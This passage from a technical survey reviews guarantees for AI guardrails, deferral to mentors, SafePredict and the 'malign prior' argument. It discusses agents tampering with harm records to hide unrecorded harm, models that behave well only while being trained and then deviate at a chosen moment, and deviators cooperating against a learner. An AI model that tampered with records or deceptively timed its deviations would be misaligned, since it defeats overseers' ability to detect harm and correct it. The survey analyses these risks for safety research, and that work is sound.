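If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the hypotheses all differ, the true hypothesis eventually becomes the heaviest and stays so. From then on, the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The true hypothesis has at least as much weight as that hypothesis and no larger a product, so it can't predict more harm. The theorem doesn't establish when the true hypothesis becomes permanently heaviest.

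An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are usually not independent, and a false hypothesis can keep a higher posterior weight than the true one forever. But by the same argument as for the imitator, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w. A guardrail can therefore form a top set with α below δw and use the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action at any step. If w is 1/1,024 and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 1/20,480.

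Bengio and colleagues tested this on a kind of slot machine with ten actions. Each action has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. An action's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. The machine explodes if the reward exceeds a threshold close to the best action's average reward, so pursuing reward is dangerous. There are 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, and the experiment used 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps each.

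A guardrail that knew the hidden list prevented almost all explosions when its limit on the probability of harm was low enough. With a limit of 10 per cent per action, it often failed, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The limit per action therefore has to be much lower than the risk one would accept for the whole run.

The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on α. It blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, which in this experiment meant a setting close to the one where the agent was least useful. When α was large,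 the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues set no limit on how overcautious the guardrail can be, and they list this as an open problem. A simple hypothesis can fit all the data and still wrongly predict harm from actions that the guardrail never allows anyone to try. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. The guardrail also needs a practical way to estimate the weights and search for the cautious hypothesis, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in those estimates.

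### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which may be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm occurs with one about when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If someone tampers with the records, the new data fit the hypothesis about records better, and the hypothesis about actual harm loses weight, perhaps a great deal. An agent could then do unrecorded harm, and its actions would seem safe from the data.

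Accurate records can't separate the two hypotheses, so collecting more of them doesn't solve this. But if α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the top set until the records first fail. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the cautious guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The guardrail has to block that attempt, because the true hypothesis may drop out of the set once the records have failed.

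Blocking an action can itself be harmful, for example when an aircraft is close to landing and can't wait for advice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding it. The predictor is meant to approximate the weighted average over hypotheses, without searching for the most cautious one. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. The proof measures danger by what the data would lead an ideal Bayesian to expect, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The paper specifies what the system must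 do to prepare its training data but doesn't give a finished method.

### Refusing without a class of hypotheses

The guarantees so far require the class to contain the true hypothesis. *SafePredict*, by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, assumes nothing about the data or the predictor whose answers it filters. The user chooses a target error rate ε, and the method decides at random in each round whether to release the predictor's answer.

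SafePredict applies exponential weights to two "experts", the predictor and a dummy that always refuses. The dummy's loss is ε, the target error rate, in every round. The predictor's loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The predictor's share of the weight is the probability of releasing its next answer. With a target of 5 per cent and a fixed learning rate, a wrong answer lowers the log-odds of release 19 times as much as a right answer raises them, so the weight moves towards the predictor if fewer than one answer in 20 is wrong.

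With the best learning rate and equal starting weights, the error rate among released answers exceeds ε by at most

2(1 − ε) · √(ln 2 / T*),

where T* is the expected number of released answers. For a target of 5 per cent and 10,000 answers, the error rate is at most 6.6 per cent. (The best learning rate depends on the run, and a practical way to choose it makes the allowed excess about 3.4 times as large.) If the predictor's long-run error rate is below the target, the expected number of refusals is finite.

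After a long run of errors, the predictor's weight can become so small that it takes very long to recover. Kocak and colleagues prevent this by moving a small share of the dummy's weight to the predictor in each round. With a share of order 1/T, the error guarantee keeps the same form, and the method starts releasing answers again soon after the predictor improves.

This method makes no assumptions, so its guarantee is weaker. A 5 per cent error rate allows about 50,000 mistakes in a million answers, whereas a mistake bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The method also needs the true label in every round, even after a refusal. It uses only past losses, so it can't detect that the current input is unusually difficult. Kocak and colleagues found that combining it with methods that refuse when the predictor's confidence is low often reduced the number of refusals.

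### Mistakes that no later success can repair

Plaut and colleagues judge the learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run instead of by its number of mistakes. This chance is the product of each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on the action taken. The learner never sees these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor which action to take. It should be almost as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

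The learner must be able to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for one input on another raises the probability of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the inputs. This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, with L = 1, and an adversary divides this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, while the other has a risk that averages 1/40,000. If the learner asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds, it knows nothing about at least 9,000 sections and picks the risky action in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is only about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can face a problem like this.

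They avoid this result by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension also works if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too tightly. Their learner uses exponential weights over the class and updates them after occasional random requests to the mentor. It also asks the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance rule limits the risk each time it does.

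If an input consists of n numbers, the added chance of catastrophe over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. For a million rounds and n = 1, this gives an added chance of 0.01 and 100,000 requests. For n = 10, it gives 0.52 and about 720,000, so the learner asks in most rounds and the guarantee is still weak. The distance assumption also rules out the most dangerous case, in which any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can't avoid all such departures if the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks to zero, even with finite VC dimension and smoothly spread inputs.

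These results compare the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so they ignore any harm the learner does by bringing about worse situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead define regret as the difference between the total rewards the mentor and the learner would each collect from the same starting state. A learner that enters a state with permanently low rewards therefore keeps accumulating regret if the mentor would have avoided that state. They prove that both this regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states and no resets. Their assumptions are similar to those of the earlier work, and the exponents again get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

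### An agent with a lot to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to a Bayesian mixture but lets the agent pursue reward directly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose by trying something new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the value recovers.

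The method depends on the variety of hypotheses in a universal mixture. For any simple event that has never happened, the mixture includes a hypothesis that everything will continue as before until the event, after which rewards will be −L. The data can't refute this hypothesis until the event occurs. If the hypothesis has a share u of the weight, it lowers the expected value of causing the event by about uL, and u is relatively large for simple events. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no sufficiently simple, computable event happens while the agent is acting on its own unless a mentor has already caused it. The mentor only has to know one safe action at each point and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

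The guarantee doesn't cover harmful events that take a long program to describe. A larger L extends it to more complex events, but the bound on the agent's performance contains a term that grows like L³. In step t, the agent also hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) so that it can learn from them. This lets it do about as well as the best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The random handovers become rarer, but each one lasts for several steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each reward worth 10 per cent less than the one before, mentors control more than a fifth of the first million steps.

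### Assumptions and costs

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" | True rule in a known class | No mistakes | Up to N − 1 requests |
| Imitation learner | True model in the class, α well below its weight | Very unlikely events stay unlikely | Bound on requests that worsens like a power of 1/w |
| Cautious guardrail | True hypothesis in the class, α below δw | No underestimate of harm, with probability 1 − δ | No limit on harmless actions blocked |
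| SafePredict | None about data or predictor | Error rate close to the target | A label in every round |
| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | Similar inputs suit similar actions, learnable mentor policy | Almost as safe as the mentor | Very many requests if inputs have many dimensions |
| Golden Handcuffs | True environment in the class, safe mentors | No simple new event unless a mentor causes it first | Long periods under mentor control |

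The choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer does. SafePredict suits a stream of minor decisions whose outcomes soon become known, such as sorting mail. It doesn't suit surgery, where one error in 20 is far too many. The imitation learner and the Golden Handcuffs agent protect against rare disasters, but their mentors have to be safe. If the mentor regularly makes a dangerous choice, the imitator may learn to make it too, and the Golden Handcuffs agent may repeat it after the mentor has made it.

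An adversary can also exploit deferral by choosing inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. With the 1,024 single-point rules, it can force 1,023 requests without the learner making a mistake. If the mentor can answer only 100 requests a day, the learner has to wait more than ten days or start guessing.

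## Hypotheses that predict well until a chosen moment

Deferral works only if some plausible hypothesis disagrees with the rest at the right time. The hardest hypotheses to guard against have been right about everything so far and will be wrong once, when it matters. A mistake bound does not rule them out because it limits the number of errors but not their timing.

### Evidence that cannot tell two rules apart

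Suppose h is the true rule, and g gives the same labels as h until round one million, when it gives the opposite label. Before that round, the labels fit both rules equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

Christiano calls such hypotheses "skeptical". One example is the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation that is about to end. Until it ends, everything looks like an ordinary universe with stable laws. A learner that gives this hypothesis a lot of weight might act strangely because it expects to be shut down in a few minutes. When the simulation doesn't end, the hypothesis loses weight, so such hypotheses can mislead the learner only a limited number of times.

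In Christiano's other example, developers keep whichever models score well in training. They may keep one that scores well only because it recognises that its survival depends on good scores. Once that is no longer true, the model may behave differently. Christiano describes both examples as outlandish and leaves open whether the problem is limited to outlandish cases.

### Two hundred more mistakes

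Suppose the true rule has weight 2⁻³⁰⁰, and a family of rules that deviate from it late has a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Under the basic bound, the weighted vote makes at most 300 mistakes in total. Once the labels have eliminated all other rules, the surviving weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each mistake at least halves this weight, which can't fall below 2⁻³⁰⁰ because the true rule survives, so the vote can make at most 200 more mistakes.

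A deterministic rule is eliminated at its first error, so a single deviating rule that holds all the weight causes only one mistake. Any number of rules that deviate in the same round also cause only one. To cause more, the rules must deviate in different rounds, and those that err in each of these rounds must hold at least half the surviving weight at that point.

Two hundred rules are enough to cause 200 errors. Suppose the first has weight 2⁻¹⁰¹ and each later rule has half the weight of the one before, down to 2⁻³⁰⁰. If the rules deviate one at a time in this order, every vote is an exact tie, and a learner that breaks every tie wrongly errs each time. In the simulation example, the hypothesis that the simulation ends today would have half the weight, the hypothesis that it ends tomorrow would have a quarter, and so on.

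MDL prediction follows only the heaviest surviving rule, so it can also fail when the deviating rules are light and numerous. The table gives the most mistakes each method can make when ties are broken in the worst possible way.

| Deviating rules | Weighted vote | Static MDL |
|---|---|---|
| One rule with all the weight | 1 | 1 |
| 200 rules, each half as heavy as the last, erring in turn | 200 | 200 |
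| 2²⁰⁰ equal rules, all erring in the same round | 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁰⁰ equal rules, each erring in a different round | 1 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

A learner that makes only one mistake may be nearly certain of the wrong label when it does, and its probabilities then give no warning. In the table's first row, the mixture gives the true label a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ in the round where the deviating rule errs. Its log loss in that round is about 200 bits, well within its limit of 300. The 200 tied votes add up to the same loss, at 1 bit each.

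### How a deviating rule could outweigh the truth

The obvious way to write a deviating rule is to copy the true rule's program and add a date, which makes the program longer by the date's codeword. The codeword for one million has 39 bits, for example, so a rule that deviates in that round has 2⁻³⁹ times the weight of the true rule. Even with one such program for every possible date, these programs can't outvote the true rule, because the weights of the dates sum to at most 1 and the programs' combined weight is therefore at most that of the true rule.

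Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out an argument, due to Christiano, that other programs might. It goes as follows:

1. The universal mixture penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time. A short program can therefore simulate an entire universe with simple laws.
2. Intelligent beings with goals may evolve in some of these universes.
3. These beings can work out that their universe has a short program, and that someone elsewhere might use its output to make predictions.
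4. They simulate worlds in which someone uses the mixture for important decisions. They then arrange for their own universe to output the data that a learner in such a world would see.
5. After many correct predictions, they change one in order to influence a decision.

The program doesn't need to contain the date of the deviation or the beings' plan, because the beings choose the date and work out the plan themselves. This is Xu's answer to the objection that a program that switches must be longer than one that doesn't.

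Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn grid cells on and off. The rules take about 4 bytes in a very terse language, the starting pattern 8 bytes, and the instructions for reading the output 2 bytes. Xu puts the plausible range for the program's length at 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, the observations that identify one important decision might contain a megabyte of information. The starting pattern is the weak point of the estimate. Ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, but nobody has shown that an 8 by 8 grid can hold one that leads to intelligent life.

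The true rule's program may also be long. If the learner predicts data from a camera, a program that simulates our universe has to specify the universe's laws, its starting conditions and which camera to read. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why specifying the camera could favor the simulators. The universal mixture gives no extra weight to data from a sensor attached to a predictor over data from, say, the inside of a star. The simulators only care about places where someone makes decisions, so they need fewer bits to specify the right one. Xu's rough figures imply that the simulators gain an advantage of 30 to 40 bits by concentrating on important decisions and on reference machines that give their universe a short program. It is unknown whether this advantage outweighs the bits needed to describe their universe.

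Wyeth once rejected the argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, and lists many conditions it depends on. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time could take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other simple universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal mixture probably isn't malign in practice.

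The argument may not depend on Solomonoff's mixture. Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff can be replaced by something more general.

### Does the error bound dispose of the worry?

Lucius Bushnaq argued in the comments on Wyeth's post that it does, at least for the mixture over programs of limited length and running time. When another commenter asked how we could know that the winning program generalizes well and has no goals of its own, Bushnaq pointed to that mixture's error bound.

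The commenter replied that a program with goals can also have a very low total error, because it can predict accurately for any length of time and then make one false prediction that serves its goals. Bushnaq answered that the bound covers the total expected error over all data points, not just the long-run or average error. The commenter already knew this but still thought such programs fit comfortably within the bound, and had offered about $400 for an explanation of how the bound could exclude them.

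Bushnaq is right about what the theorem covers, but the example with weights 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻³⁰⁰ supports the commenter. A single deviating rule uses 200 of the 300 bits in one disastrous round, and the theorem still holds. The commenter also mentioned false predictions about actions the learner is unlikely to choose. If the learner never takes an action, it never sees the label, so a false prediction about it adds nothing to the total.

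They also disagreed about whether a general-purpose learner inside the mixture would ever be the shortest way to write a good predictor, and neither gave a proof. Bushnaq doubted it, but the commenter thought it easily could be, because a moderately complex world may take more bits to describe than a program that learns about it.

### Making single errors tolerable

Christiano prefers systems that can survive a few badly timed errors, which is a good answer if each error does limited harm. If no error can cost more than $100, then 200 errors cost at most $20,000, no matter who chooses when they happen. If random checks cover only 1 per cent of decisions, the limit on the expected cost rises to $2 million.

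This reply fails when a single error can do unlimited or permanent damage. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes a learner that expects a reward from its simulators if it hands over all its power. By the time the reward fails to arrive, the learner can't take the power back. Wyeth adds that a predicted punishment can stay credible longer than a predicted reward. A learner that obeys a threat never finds out whether the punishment would have followed, so the hypothesis behind the threat may never make an observable error.

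### Asking before the moment comes

A deviating rule must disagree with the true rule when it deviates, so a learner that consults both can ask for help in time. Cohen's imitation learner, presented in the 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, uses this idea. Inner alignment means ensuring that a trained model pursues the aim its developers trained it for. In the comments, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and others debated how many requests for help the learner would need.

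Christiano described a case with N decisions and N hypotheses, only one of which is true. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis recommends against the correct action. One hypothesis therefore disagrees with all the rest every time, and the learner can't tell when that hypothesis is right. The learner has to ask N times, so the number of requests grows like 1/w, where w is the true hypothesis's weight. Christiano thought w for a model of a human could be below 2^(−10¹⁴).

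Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and that the paper's bound was worse, but thought it unrealistic for a whole run to look like this. Early on, at least half of the rules heavier than the truth would probably fail to predict an ordinary observation, such as the wording of a paragraph. The learner would therefore eliminate them quickly, leaving only those that predict well until a chosen moment. The number of requests would then depend on the weight of these remaining rules relative to the truth.

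Kosoy proposed an algorithm that makes this explicit. It assumes that the truth has a weight of at least δ and that all harmful hypotheses together weigh at most ε. The learner predicts a label if the surviving hypotheses that favor it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if there are no others. Otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε means that the harmless hypotheses favor the same label on their own. While the surviving weight is far above ε, each request removes about half of it. After that, each request removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is roughly

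log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 2⁻³⁰⁰, this is 100 plus 2²⁰⁰ requests. The weighted vote would make at most 200 mistakes in place of those 2²⁰⁰ requests. As a compromise, the learner can make a request only when the lighter side of the vote holds at least 1/1,024 of the surviving weight. By the inequality from the earlier discussion of deferral, it then makes at most 19 mistakes and about 142,000 requests. This is practical in many settings, but only if the 19 mistakes are tolerable.

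Christiano accepted Kosoy's analysis for deterministic demonstrators, but expected about (ε/δ)² requests if the demonstrator acts partly at random, since a harmful hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly. The main open question was the size of ε/δ. If models take a trillion bits, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than a harmful one, a difference of one part in ten billion. That would make ε/δ about 10³⁰.

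Cohen's best guess was that the intended model needs fewer bits than a harmful one. A harmful model has to compute the truth before it can determine when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A program that works out how to simulate a human could therefore be shorter than the simulation. Nobody in the thread settled this central disagreement.

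They also disagreed about how the deviators would time their errors. Christiano argued that if the learner is limited to a billion requests and faces a billion competent deviators, they can do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen answered that a deviation triggers the request, so a deviator gains nothing by using up requests for the benefit of others. Hubinger suggested that deviators could cooperate, and another commenter that some might share goals. Cohen thought such models would have little weight, but conceded that it might be hard to turn this reasoning into anything better than an extra assumption. His argument depends on which programs are likely, whereas a mistake bound holds for every sequence.

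### The truth must stay among the plausible models

Deferral also works only if the true model is in the set that the learner consults, so Cohen's imitator needs a threshold α well below the true model's unknown prior weight. If α is 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in the running example, the true model falls outside the set once only it and one deviator of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ remain, because its share is then 2⁻²⁰⁰. The imitator then follows the deviator without asking. Hubinger worried that models could imitate the true model until it drops out of the set and then all deviate together. Cohen replied that the true model is very unlikely to drop out if α is low enough.

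Setting α below 2⁻³⁰⁰ to be safe makes the limit on requests very weak. With two possible actions, the bound on the sum of the cubed request probabilities exceeds 10³⁶². Christiano also raised two practical problems. Efficient methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and consulting enough competing hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many systems stop to make requests at the same moment.

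Hubinger first objected that the post assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian, then withdrew the objection after realising that the Bayesian updating represented the training process. Hubinger still thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy replied that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is real progress.

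### A prior that favors the truth

Changing the prior could lower ε/δ directly. Kosoy suggested choosing the laws of the universe by simplicity and the rule that locates the observer within it by how little computation it needs. Every hypothesis could then use many bits for this rule, so the simulators would lose their advantage in finding the right camera. Christiano feared that a clever attacker would exploit any gap between the written prior and the right one. Kosoy was more optimistic, expecting most biases to affect ε and δ similarly because beings who evolved in universes favored by a biased prior would tend to share the bias and target similar universes.

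A prior can also favor programs that run quickly. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* names simplicity and running time as the two most natural preferences for a learner. A strict time limit excludes programs that simulate universes containing intelligent beings. But Bushnaq's critic pointed out that it usually excludes our own universe too, since simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The learner is left with efficient approximations, one of which could be a learner with goals of its own.

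The designer also can't rely on data to correct a poor choice of prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes the standard response that Solomonoff priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but that convergence doesn't help before the deviation. If one machine makes the deviator 2²⁰⁰ times as heavy as the truth and another makes it half as heavy as the truth, only the first makes the vote err at the deviation, and no observation before then reveals which machine the designer has chosen.
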